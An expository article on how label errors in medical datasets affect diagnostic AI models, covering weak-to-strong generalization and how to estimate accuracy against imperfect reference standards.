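Random flips between two labels pull the average towards one half, but they can't push it past that point unless more than half the labels are wrong. With ten digits, the right digit can remain the most common label at even higher error rates. When 80% of the labels are wrong, each of the nine wrong digits gets about 9% of all the labels, while the right digit gets 20%.

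To become more accurate than its labels, a model needs more cases than it would if the labels were correct. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, value a noisy label by how much of a correct label's information it still carries. By their formula, when two diagnoses are equally common and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, 1,000 labels are worth about 280 correct ones. Medical datasets often have few cases to spare. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images* reports that models reading tissue slides could tolerate about 10% wrong labels for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and about 20% for lung and colon cancer, where there were more than two possible labels.

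The errors also have to run in both directions. Suppose pathologists miss 40% of a certain kind of cancer but never label benign tissue as cancer. An appearance that is cancer 80% of the time is then labelled cancer only 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), so the model calls it benign. The model still ranks the cases correctly, and lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 would correct the error. But choosing the new cut-off requires knowing the miss rate, which the labels don't contain. Lopsided errors are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes errors in cancer datasets as more often lopsided than uniform, and the skin pathologists who disagreed with their panel mostly chose a less serious class.

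A model can learn to give more weight to the more reliable doctors. Guan and colleagues studied retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph again repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. The researchers trained a network to predict the grade each of 31 doctors would give, and then learned how much weight to give each prediction. This network made fewer errors than one trained on the average of the doctors' grades, which misgraded 23.83% of the test photographs. However, weighting can't correct a mistake that all 31 doctors make.

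### Errors that experts share do not average out

The uncommon tumour described earlier has small scattered cells that look like inflammation. If every pathologist calls it benign, the average label for that appearance is 0, and training on a million more biopsies labelled the same way would only bring the model's prediction closer to that wrong answer.

A consensus panel removes many of its members' independent mistakes but keeps the mistakes they share. If three pathologists each make independent mistakes in 20% of cases, their majority is wrong in about 10%. But if all three learned the same wrong rule, the majority is wrong every time the rule applies. Voting therefore gives cleaner labels, but a model can learn a larger share of the errors that remain.

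Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, measured how much of this a network learns. They used 804 photographs of skin lesions, half melanomas and half ordinary moles according to biopsy. Dermatologists from nine German university hospitals diagnosed the lesions from the photographs, giving about 21 votes per image. The researchers trained one network on the majority vote and another on the biopsy results. They tested both on 384 of the images, never testing a network on images it had trained on.

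| Labels used for training | Agreement with dermatologists' majority | Agreement with biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

On the same images, the dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the biopsy 65.1% of the time. The network trained on their labels matched it 64.2% of the time, so it was no more accurate than they were.

One can calculate from these figures that the network trained on the dermatologists' labels agreed with them on about 80% of the images they had got right and 65% of those they had got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the appearance of the lesion, the second figure would have been about 20%. Some lesions are misleading, and the network trained on biopsies also made the same mistake on about 37% of the images the dermatologists had got wrong. The gap between 37% and 65% is a rough measure of what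 the first network learned from the dermatologists' errors. The dataset was small, and the lesions were harder to diagnose than average, since a doctor had thought each of them worth a biopsy.

Xu and colleagues compared random and systematic errors. For the systematic errors, they had BiomedCLIP, a general medical AI model that matches images with text, label small patches of lymph node as containing cancer or not. It got 27.2% of them wrong. For the random errors, they flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random. Networks trained on 50,000 labels from the set with random errors, together with between 10 and 1,000 correct ones, reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, where guessing would again give 0.5. Networks trained on BiomedCLIP's labels reached only 0.84 to 0.85.

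Chest X-rays gave the opposite result. BiomedCLIP's labels only separated abnormal X-rays from normal ones, but they were more useful than randomly flipped labels for most of the 15 categories, and the networks trained on them had an average AUC 0.03 to 0.04 higher. Random errors average out with enough data, but a dataset may be far too small for that when a disease is rare. Hernias, for example, appeared in 0.2% of the images. Among 10,000 X-rays, 20 would show a hernia, and flipping 28.3% of the labels at random would add about 2,800 false hernia labels.

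### Why a student may not copy its teacher's mistakes

Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large, general collection of images or text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it with the experts' labels. After pretraining, the network represents its inputs in ways that make some rules much easier to learn than others.

Suppose a pretrained model can already tell whether cells have broken out of a milk duct. Pathologists labeled its training slides correctly except for one pale batch, where they overlooked the escaped cells. To reproduce the labels exactly, the model would have to learn to label slides by whether cells have escaped, and also learn an exception for pale slides. With limited training it may learn only the general rule, and it will then label the pale slides correctly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea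 of complementary knowledge to explain how a model with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy.

A rare but real subtype of a disease would also look like an exception to a simple rule, so a model that ignores the experts' exceptions may discard their most valuable knowledge.

The best-known experiments on this used language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The OpenAI researchers used a small model, the teacher, in place of the people and a much larger model, the student, in place of the more capable system. They trained the teacher on correct answers, then trained the student on the teacher's answers to new questions. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student becomes more accurate than the teacher.

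To measure it, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling, and calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of it.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

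The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must also have copied some of the teachers' errors. On the preference task, students much larger than their teachers often improved early in training and then got worse, because they began to fit the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

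Burns and colleagues improved results on the language questions by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's label. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same term would presumably also reinforce the student's confident mistakes, and it did lower accuracy on some tasks.

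These results may not carry over to diagnosis. As Burns and colleagues point out, their large models had pretrained on text by people who could do such tasks well, so the weak labels only had to draw out what the models had already learned. A model might likewise have already learned what an invasive tumour looks like. It is much less likely to have learned which tumours will kill, if nobody has ever been able to tell from a slide. The measure also requires correct answers, both to set the ceiling and to score the models, and these are missing when a model and a panel disagree.

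### What disagreement with the teacher can show

Burns and colleagues noticed that students who disagreed more with their teachers also tended to improve on them more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

error(student) ≤ error(teacher) − disagreement(student, teacher).

The teacher's error, the student's error and the difference between their predictions are all measured as average squared differences. If the teacher gives a lesion a 0.7 risk of being cancer and the true risk is 0.9, the squared difference for that lesion is 0.2² = 0.04. If the teacher's average error is 0.20 and the student differs from the teacher by an average of 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

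This result seems useful for judging a disputed diagnosis, because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the truth, but it depends on four conditions. Error must be measured as squared error. The rules available to the student must form a convex set, which means that any blend of two available rules is also available. The true rule must be one of the available rules. And the student must find the available rule that best fits the teacher's labels over all possible cases, not just over a sample.

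The proof treats the truth, the teacher and the student as three points, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The student is the available point nearest the teacher. Since the truth is also available, so is every point on the straight line from the student to the truth. None of these points can be closer to the teacher than the student is, so the angle at the student between the lines to the truth and to the teacher must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging this gives the inequality.

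The student drops the part of the teacher's error that it cannot express. Whether the student can represent the truth matters a great deal, as an example with two equally common kinds of lesion, A and B, shows. The experts, who are the teacher here, give A a risk of 0.7 and B a risk of 0.3. The student cannot tell A from B, so it must give both the same risk, and 0.5 fits the experts' labels best. Its disagreement with them is 0.2² = 0.04.

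- If the true risk is 0.5 for both kinds, the experts' error is 0.04 and the model's is 0. They saw a difference that doesn't exist, and the inequality holds exactly.
- If the true risks are 0.9 and 0.1, the experts' error is again 0.04, but the model's is 0.4² = 0.16. The inequality would have put it at 0, and it fails because the true rule treats A and B differently, which the model cannot do.

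The model, the labels, the disagreement and the size of the experts' error are the same in both cases, but the model is perfect in one and has four times the experts' error in the other. We therefore can't tell from disagreement alone who is right. We can use the inequality only if we already have reason to believe that the model can represent the truth.

Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the two roles in a simulation, so that the better model taught the weaker one. Disagreement then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. In another simulation, they sharply cut the pretraining data and the larger network performed worse than the smaller one, so a larger model isn't always the stronger one.

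They also proved a version for less ideal conditions, with extra error terms. One grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could easily outweigh a disagreement of 0.08. Another shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of cases, so halving it takes sixteen times as many cases. These terms can matter in practice. When the researchers trained models to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the simple bound (the teacher's error minus its disagreement with the student) was 0.90 for the best pair, but the student's actual error was 1.07. The bound was too low for all eight teachers they tried, though they could still use it to pick out the best student.

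Later work relaxes the conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to the error measure that developers normally use for classification. The convexity condition is harder to remove. It holds when developers adjust only the last layer of a network, but usually not when they retrain the whole network. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the condition, but its result includes an extra term that can count against the student unless convexity holds.

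### When a student cannot beat its teacher

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three ways, in simplified models, that a student model can become more accurate than the teacher model that labelled its data. In the simplest, the teacher has fitted the accidents of its own training data too closely, and the student smooths them away. The amount of smoothing depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme settings in a model. In this setting, the teacher's ideal penalty equals the variance of the noise in its labels multiplied by the number of measured features per training case. If the teacher's penalty is already at or above that value, a student that learns in the same way can't do better, because more smoothing only removes real detail.

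A student can still beat a well-tuned teacher if the student's penalty suits the task better, for example because of better pretraining. In the third case, which is the most interesting for medicine, the student learns an easy part of the task from the teacher and supplies a hard part from its pretraining. For example, a model might learn from pathologists' labels which question to answer, then use what it learned about tissue in pretraining to answer it better than they do.

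Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, prove a more pessimistic result about plain training on a weak teacher's labels. If the teacher is biased and the student starts with a bias of its own, training leaves the student somewhere between its starting point and the teacher, and more data does not fix this. The result is compatible with the inequality above. Their student can represent the teacher's mistake in full, so it may copy the mistake exactly, and the inequality guarantees no gain when student and teacher agree.

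To fix this, the researchers use the weak labels as examples of the task and have the strong model write better ones. In one demonstration, a weak language model answered a question in the style of a pirate but named the wrong actor as the star of a film. Given other pirate-style answers as examples, GPT-3.5 wrote a new answer in the same style with the right actor. The researchers then train on these improved answers. The method works only if the strong model has already learned the facts.

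In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) study a mathematical model in which a teacher's labels are barely better than guessing. They prove that a strong student trained on those labels either succeeds or does no better than guessing, depending on the conditions.

Xu and colleagues trained student networks that had little relevant prior knowledge on medical images, mixing BiomedCLIP's labels with varying numbers of the datasets' own labels, which they treated as correct. A network trained on 10 correct labels for lymph node patches had an AUC of 0.579, and adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels raised it to 0.846. With 5,000 correct labels, the AUC was 0.970, and adding the same 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. BiomedCLIP's labels stopped helping at about 100 correct labels for lymph nodes, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500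 for chest X-rays.

BiomedCLIP's own AUC on the lymph node patches was about 0.84. Six networks that relied mainly on its labels scored close to that, between 0.841 and 0.865, even though the largest had eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. They probably didn't improve much on BiomedCLIP because five had been pretrained on general images and the sixth had no pretraining, so none had learned enough about tissue to correct many of the labels.

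The researchers derive a rule from this: developers should first train a network on the correct labels alone, compare it on held-out cases with what the weak labels can achieve, and add the weak labels only if the network does worse. The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 in which the effect was statistically clear. Even when average accuracy improves, results for one group can get worse. BiomedCLIP's score for "abnormal" was also used as the label for "no finding", which means the opposite, so the weak labels made networks worse at recognising healthy patients even though the average over all 15 categories improved.

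A few hundred trustworthy labels can be more useful than tens of thousands of doubtful ones. A hospital therefore has reason to spend money on biopsies, molecular tests or follow-up for a small group of patients before it collects more experts' opinions.

### Training on a different target

The surest way to avoid the experts' errors is to train the model on something other than their opinions. Such a model can be more accurate than the experts without being more accurate than its own labels. For example, the network that Hekler and colleagues trained on biopsy results agreed with biopsy more often than the dermatologists' majority opinion did. Labels can also come from a molecular test of the tumour or, as in a study of knee X-rays, from patients' own reports of pain. These labels contain errors too. A biopsy result for a skin lesion is itself a pathologist's opinion, and pathologists often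 disagree about early melanoma.

In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022) tested the approach on MRI scans of the prostate. Radiologists outline suspicious areas on these scans, but some tumours are barely visible. The researchers used scans from 115 men who later had their prostates removed, 75 for training and 40 for testing. They cut each prostate into slices that matched the scan, using a mould printed from that scan. Software then transferred the outline of the cancer from the tissue to the image, to show where the cancer had been at the time of the scan.

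The radiologists outlined about 68% of the volume that the pathologist marked, and in 11% of the men they outlined nothing although the prostate contained clinically significant cancer. The researchers had already removed outlines that contained no cancer, so the remaining errors in the radiologists' labels were mainly missed cancer.

They then trained the same models on four sets of labels: the radiologists' outlines, a pathologist's outlines, and two versions from an AI program that grades prostate tissue. They tested the trained models on the 40 surgical patients and on a separate group of men whose only available labels were radiologists' outlines checked by biopsy. The table gives the AUC for finding cancer with the model design that did best overall.

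| Labels used for training | Scored on pathologist's labels, 40 men | Scored on radiologists' labels, 160 men |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Pathologist | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Tissue-grading AI, whole lesions | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Tissue-grading AI, pixel by pixel | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The models trained on labels from tissue did better when scored against tissue, but the evidence is modest. The differences were small compared with the variation between patients, and all the scans came from one hospital. With one of the other three designs, the model trained on radiologists' labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on the pathologist's (0.88 against 0.86). Transferring outlines from tissue to scan also introduced errors of two to three millimetres. Still, with nearly every design, models trained on the tissue-grading AI's labels scored higher than those trained on radiologists'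 labels. The AI's labels are also more practical than a pathologist's, because no pathologist has time to grade every gland in a whole prostate by hand.

The order reverses when the models are scored on radiologists' labels, and the model trained on radiologists' outlines comes ahead of the one trained on the pathologist's tissue-based labels. Both models found 70% of the outlined cancers, but the radiologist-trained model cleared 85% of the areas without an outlined cancer, while the pathologist-trained model cleared 73%. The pathologist-trained model therefore flagged more areas that the radiologists had not marked, and the radiologists' labels cannot show how many of these were tumours they had missed.

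## Measuring accuracy when the reference standard is itself imperfect

If we knew how often the radiologists were wrong, we could calculate how much a good prostate model's score should drop when it is measured against their outlines. The calculation is simple if the model's errors are independent of the radiologists' errors. In that case, a model that makes half as many errors as the radiologists can still get an unimpressive score.

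### How a better model gets a poor score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An expert panel labels all 1,000 with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, so it misses 30 of the 200 and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800 as diseased. A model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, so it misses 10 and wrongly labels 24 as diseased. The panel makes 70 errors and the model makes 34, but an evaluator who has only the panel's labels can't calculate either total.

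The evaluator's results depend on how much the model's errors overlap with the panel's. The simplest assumption is conditional independence: among patients with the same true state, an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other. The model then catches 95% of the diseased patients the panel caught and 95% of those the panel missed. The number of diseased patients caught by both is 200 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 161.5. The same multiplication gives the rest of the table, which includes fractions because the numbers are averages.

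| True state | Panel's label | Model's answer | Patients | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Diseased | Diseased | 161.5 | Both |
| Diseased | Diseased | Healthy | 8.5 | Panel |
| Diseased | Healthy | Diseased | 28.5 | Model |
| Diseased | Healthy | Healthy | 1.5 | Neither |
| Healthy | Diseased | Diseased | 1.2 | Neither |
| Healthy | Diseased | Healthy | 38.8 | Model |
| Healthy | Healthy | Diseased | 22.8 | Panel |
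| Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | 737.2 | Both |

The panel calls 210 patients diseased and the model flags 162.7 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 77.5%. The panel calls 790 healthy and the model clears 738.7 of them, which gives an apparent specificity of 93.5%. The panel and the model disagree about roughly 99 patients. The model is right about 67 of these, but all 99 count as its errors.

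To write this generally, let π be the share of patients with the disease, Seₘ and Spₘ the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference standard. Then

apparent sensitivity = [π Seₘ Seᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Spₘ)(1 − Spᵣ)] / [π Seᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Spᵣ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − π) Spₘ Spᵣ + π(1 − Seₘ)(1 − Seᵣ)] / [(1 − π) Spᵣ + π(1 − Seᵣ)].

Each numerator includes the patients whom both get wrong, because a shared error also counts as agreement.

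Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, rearrange these formulas to show how much the model loses:

lost sensitivity = (1 − π)(1 − Spᵣ)(Seₘ + Spₘ − 1) / (share of patients the reference calls diseased).

In the example, the loss in sensitivity is 0.04 × 0.92 / 0.21, or 17.5 percentage points. This loss would disappear if the panel never called a healthy patient diseased, however many diseased patients it missed. The loss in specificity would instead disappear if the panel never missed a diseased patient. The factor Seₘ + Spₘ − 1 grows as the model improves, so a better model loses more of both. In this example, even a perfect model would have an apparent sensitivity of only 81.0% and an apparent specificity of 96.2%.

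The loss can be far greater when a disease is rare, because a few false labels per hundred healthy patients can outnumber the true cases. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients whose labels came from a language model reading radiology reports. With 10% of patients diseased, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity would mix 1,000 correct positives with 900 false ones. A diagnostic model that made no mistakes at all would then appear to have a sensitivity of about 53%. (The paper's abstract pairs this figure with a label specificity of 95%, but that would give about 69%.)

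### Why training on the experts' labels breaks the assumption

A model trained on the panel's labels tends to repeat the panel's errors, as the network trained on dermatologists' votes did. This raises its apparent accuracy, because the errors it shares with the panel count as correct answers.

The table compares four models on the same 1,000 patients, all scored against the same panel.

| Model | True errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
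|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel exactly | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| As accurate as the panel, independent errors | 70 | 69.8% | 92.0% |
| More accurate than the panel, independent errors | 34 | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| More accurate than the panel, errors overlap as far as possible | 34 | 92.4% | 97.5% |

A developer who chose by score would pick the exact copy, which makes twice as many errors as the models in the last two rows. Those two models have the same true accuracy, but their apparent sensitivities differ by 15 percentage points. In the last row, the apparent sensitivity is below the true 95%, while the apparent specificity is slightly above the true 97%. The panel's mistakes lower a model's score and mistakes the model shares with the panel raise it, so the net bias can be positive or negative.

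*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) reviews earlier work that reached similar conclusions. A test looks better than it is when its errors are strongly correlated with those of the reference, and weakly correlated errors can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the labels have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and prevalence is 10%. The model's apparent sensitivity would be 63% in Chavoshi and colleagues' worst case and 100% in their best case. The difference depends only on which patients the errors fall on.

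Training on labels from another source, such as a molecular test, makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons tests err together: they may measure the same thing, or they may all work less well on mild disease. Suppose half of the 200 diseased patients have advanced tumours, which the panel and the model always catch. Of the early tumours, the panel catches 70% and the model 90%. Their overall sensitivities are still 85% and 95%, but even if their errors are independent within each stage, the panel and the model now both miss three patients on average instead of 1.5.

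Subtil and colleagues point out that errors can also be negatively correlated when two tests are good at finding different subgroups of patients. A model that recognised the scattered-cell tumours the panel overlooks, but missed some tumours the panel finds easy, would score lower than the independence formula predicts.

### Combining several tests into one standard

If one reference is unreliable, researchers can combine several. A composite reference standard uses a rule fixed in advance to turn the results of two or more imperfect tests into a single label. Under an "or" rule, a patient counts as diseased if any test is positive, and under an "and" rule, only if all of them are.

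Suppose a second panel labels the same 1,000 patients. This panel is as accurate as the first and independent of both the first panel and the model. The model's true sensitivity and specificity are still 95% and 97%.

| Reference standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First panel alone | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Diseased if either panel says so | 68.8% | 96.4% |
| Diseased if both panels say so | 93.7% | 91.0% |

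The "or" rule correctly labels nearly every diseased patient, but it also labels 78 healthy people as diseased, which lowers the model's apparent sensitivity. The "and" rule labels only two healthy people as diseased, but it labels 55 or 56 diseased patients as healthy. The model detects most of these patients, and its correct detections are counted as false positives, which lowers its apparent specificity.

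Subtil and colleagues show that when errors are independent, neither rule can make a useful test look better than it is. An evaluator who accepts independence could take the sensitivity from the "and" rule and the specificity from the "or" rule, since both rules give underestimates and these are the higher ones. Their example, which uses numbers typical of infections such as chlamydia, supports the same choice. The choice of rule changes the apparent sensitivity by 25 points here, which is a good reason to make it before seeing any results.

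A composite helps much less if its components make the same errors. Two panels that learned from the same atlas would overlook the same tumours, so adding the second would change few labels. Errors that the model shares with one component can also distort its score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, which recommends a standardised composite for typhoid, gives a hypothetical example in which a new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. Its measured sensitivity against the composite is 52.5% when all errors are independent, and 75.4% when its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with those of one component. The higher figure is closer to the true value only because two biases nearly cancel.

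### Estimating accuracy without choosing a reference

Latent class analysis can estimate diagnostic accuracy without a reference standard. It treats each patient's true state as unobserved, or latent, and finds the prevalence and error rates that best fit the pattern of results across all the tests.

The results of two tests on one group of patients are not enough on their own to determine the tests' error rates. They give four counts: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. Since the four must add up to the number of patients, only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), so many different sets of error rates would fit the counts equally well. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) therefore recommends this design for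 AI classifiers only where analysts already know a good deal about the classifiers or the prevalence.

In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that giving both tests to a second population overcomes the shortage. This adds three free counts but only one unknown, the second population's prevalence, so there are six of each. The method works because the amount of disease differs between the populations while the tests' error rates stay the same. In a screening clinic where almost nobody is ill, nearly all positive results are false alarms, so they can be used to estimate how often each test raises one. In a specialist clinic full of ill patients, most disagreements occur because one test has missed disease, so they can be used to estimate how often each test does so. Giving three tests to a single population also works, with seven free counts and seven unknowns.

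*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the three assumptions behind Hui and Walter's method: the prevalence differs between the two populations, the tests are equally accurate in both, and their errors are conditionally independent. Two clinics with different prevalences are easy to find, but it is harder to find two where the tests are equally accurate, because patients in a screening clinic tend to have earlier tumours, which are easier to miss.

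The independence assumption is most problematic for a model trained on the panel's labels. If the model copies the panel exactly, the two never disagree in either population. Under conditional independence, perfect agreement is possible only if neither ever errs, so the analysis estimates 100% sensitivity and specificity for both the model and the panel, although each makes 70 errors per 1,000 patients.

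An independent third test doesn't solve this. Suppose a laboratory adds a stain with a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 97%, which makes it the best of the three tests. The model and the panel still agree on every patient, so the analysis treats their shared answer as the truth. It therefore ranks the stain last, with an estimated sensitivity of 77.5% and an estimated specificity of 93.5%.

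Two models' errors may not be independent even when developers try to make them so. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) trained two different kinds of classifier on different columns of a dataset to predict which of 32,561 adults earned more than $50,000 a year. It then applied Hui and Walter's method without the correct answers, using men and women as the two populations. The method estimated the share of high earners well. Its 95% interval contained the true share for men and missed it by 0.007 for women. But the intervals for the classifiers' error rates did not contain the actual values. The two classifiers may have tended to misclassify the same people, or they may have been less accurate for one sex than the other, which would violate a different assumption of the method.

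Analysts can drop the independence assumption by adding terms for errors that particular tests share. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* reports a fairly successful attempt with five tests for the gut bacterium campylobacter on 623 patient samples. The best model allowed for dependence among three tests that work by the same chemical principle. By its estimates, bacterial culture, the usual reference, misses a fair number of infections, and researchers underestimate the accuracy of all the newer tests when they score them against culture. One of the newer tests had an estimated sensitivity of 98.5% and specificity of 97.9%.

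In that study, the tests' chemistry suggested which errors would be related. Without such knowledge, the data may not help much in identifying them. Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different patterns of dependence can fit the same results equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a latent class analysis is correct.

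### Weighing several readers against one another

Diagnostic datasets often include several experts' separate answers, which makes another version of the method possible. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed estimating each expert's habits and each patient's true state together. They described an expert's habits with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the chance of each answer for each true state. These matrices can show that one pathologist often calls atypia benign while another leans towards diagnosing cancer.

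*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the usual procedure, expectation maximisation. The computer starts with a provisional diagnosis for each patient, such as the majority vote. It compares each reader's diagnoses with the provisional ones to estimate the confusion matrices, then uses the matrices to calculate each patient's probability of disease. It repeats both steps, using the latest probabilities in place of the provisional diagnoses, until the estimates stop changing.

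The result can differ from the majority's diagnosis. Suppose half of all patients are diseased, reader A has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and readers B and C have 60% for both. A calls a patient diseased, and B and C say healthy. A's answer is nine times as likely for a diseased patient as for a healthy one (0.9 / 0.1), while B's and C's are each two thirds as likely (0.4 / 0.6). Multiplying these ratios gives 9 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4, so the odds are four to one that A is right.

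This calculation assumes that readers assessing the same patient err independently. If B and C share a mistaken rule, their agreement raises their estimated reliability and lowers A's. A correct reader, or a correct model entered as another reader, then loses influence each time it rightly disagrees with them. For this reason, Olayinka treats the labels that a similar procedure produced for the breast cancer nuclei as a statistical construct rather than biological truth.

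*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts both methods to check the calibration of a finished model that gives probabilities. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk are ill. The researchers group cases by the model's score and use these groups in place of Hui and Walter's two populations, so a single hospital can supply both. In diagnosis, however, the model probably gives middling scores to the patients experts also find hardest to diagnose, so the experts' error rates may well differ between groups.

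### What the counts can show without independence

An evaluator who doesn't know how the errors are related can still work out the best and worst cases. In the example, the panel made 70 errors and the model disagreed with it about 98.6 patients. Let *a* be the number of disputed cases in which the model is right. The model is wrong in the other 98.6 − *a* disputed cases, and it shares the panel's remaining 70 − *a* errors, so

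model's errors = (98.6 − *a*) + (70 − *a*) = 168.6 − 2*a*.

The model cannot correct more errors than the panel made, so *a* is at most 70. The model may therefore have made between 29 and 169 errors. Obradović gives formulas for the corresponding limits on sensitivity and specificity, which require the reference's accuracy but no assumption about dependence. In this example, the limits are 61% and 96% for the model's sensitivity and 89% and 97% for its specificity. The true values lie within these ranges, but so do values much worse than the panel's.

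Obradović also shows how to narrow the limits by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that whenever the reference is wrong, the model is more likely than not to repeat its error. In the example, the model could then correct at most 35 of the panel's 70 errors, so it would have made at least 99 errors itself. If the model and panel made errors independently, the same four counts would mean that the model made 34. The counts are therefore consistent with the model making about half as many errors as the panel or at least 40% more, depending on the assumption.

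A model trained on experts' labels could realistically tend to agree with the experts when they are wrong. The network trained on dermatologists' votes repeated well over half of their mistakes, so the independence formula would probably have overestimated the network's accuracy.

Obradović's main example is BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that researchers had scored against laboratory PCR tests. It appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If PCR itself catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The rapid test had looked better than it was because both tests use a swab from the nose or throat, and both are likely to miss an infection if the swab picked up no virus.

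These bounds still depend on knowing how accurate the reference is. Measuring that seems to require a better reference, whose own accuracy we would also need to know. Obradović suggests using evidence from outside the usual studies, such as autopsies or tissue from later operations, and entering a range of plausible values for the reference's accuracy instead of just one. The bounds then widen to allow for every value in the range.

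Analysts can also run a sensitivity analysis, varying their assumptions and reporting how much the estimate changes. Olayinka did this for a more modest target, the chance that the AI agrees with a future qualified reader. The estimate for unaided readers ranged from 42% to 65%, compared with a raw figure of 55%, depending on the assumptions about the readers, the missing answers and the link between AI and human errors. If agreement with a reader is this uncertain, a single precise figure for agreement with the truth deserves some suspicion.

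### Why re-testing only the disputed cases misleads

Discrepant resolution means using the best available test to re-test only the patients about whom the model and the panel disagree, correcting the reference standard with the results, and recalculating the model's accuracy. This can raise the measured accuracy of a model whose diagnoses are random, even if the re-test is perfect.

A model that ignores the scans and flags 20% of the same 1,000 patients at random would, on average, flag 40 of the 200 diseased patients and 160 of the 800 healthy ones. Its true sensitivity would be 20% and its true specificity 80%, and it would get the same figures when scored against the panel.

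The model agrees with the panel that 42 patients are diseased and that 632 are healthy. Nobody re-tests these 674 patients. Among the other 326, the perfect test finds 136 diseased patients whom only the panel had identified and six whom only the model had. The corrected standard therefore contains 42 + 136 + 6 = 184 diseased patients, of whom the model flagged 48. This correction raises the model's measured sensitivity from 20% to 26% and its specificity from 80% to 81%.

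The increase comes from the cases that nobody checked. Eight of the 42 patients whom both called diseased are healthy, but they count as the model's successes. Twenty-four diseased patients whom both missed are left out of the calculation, when they should count as the model's failures.

Discrepant resolution does worst with the models that have learned the most errors from their labels. The good model with independent errors would score 95.7% and 97.2% after a perfect re-test, very close to the true 95% and 97%. The exact copy of the panel would keep its 100%, because it has no disputed cases to re-test.

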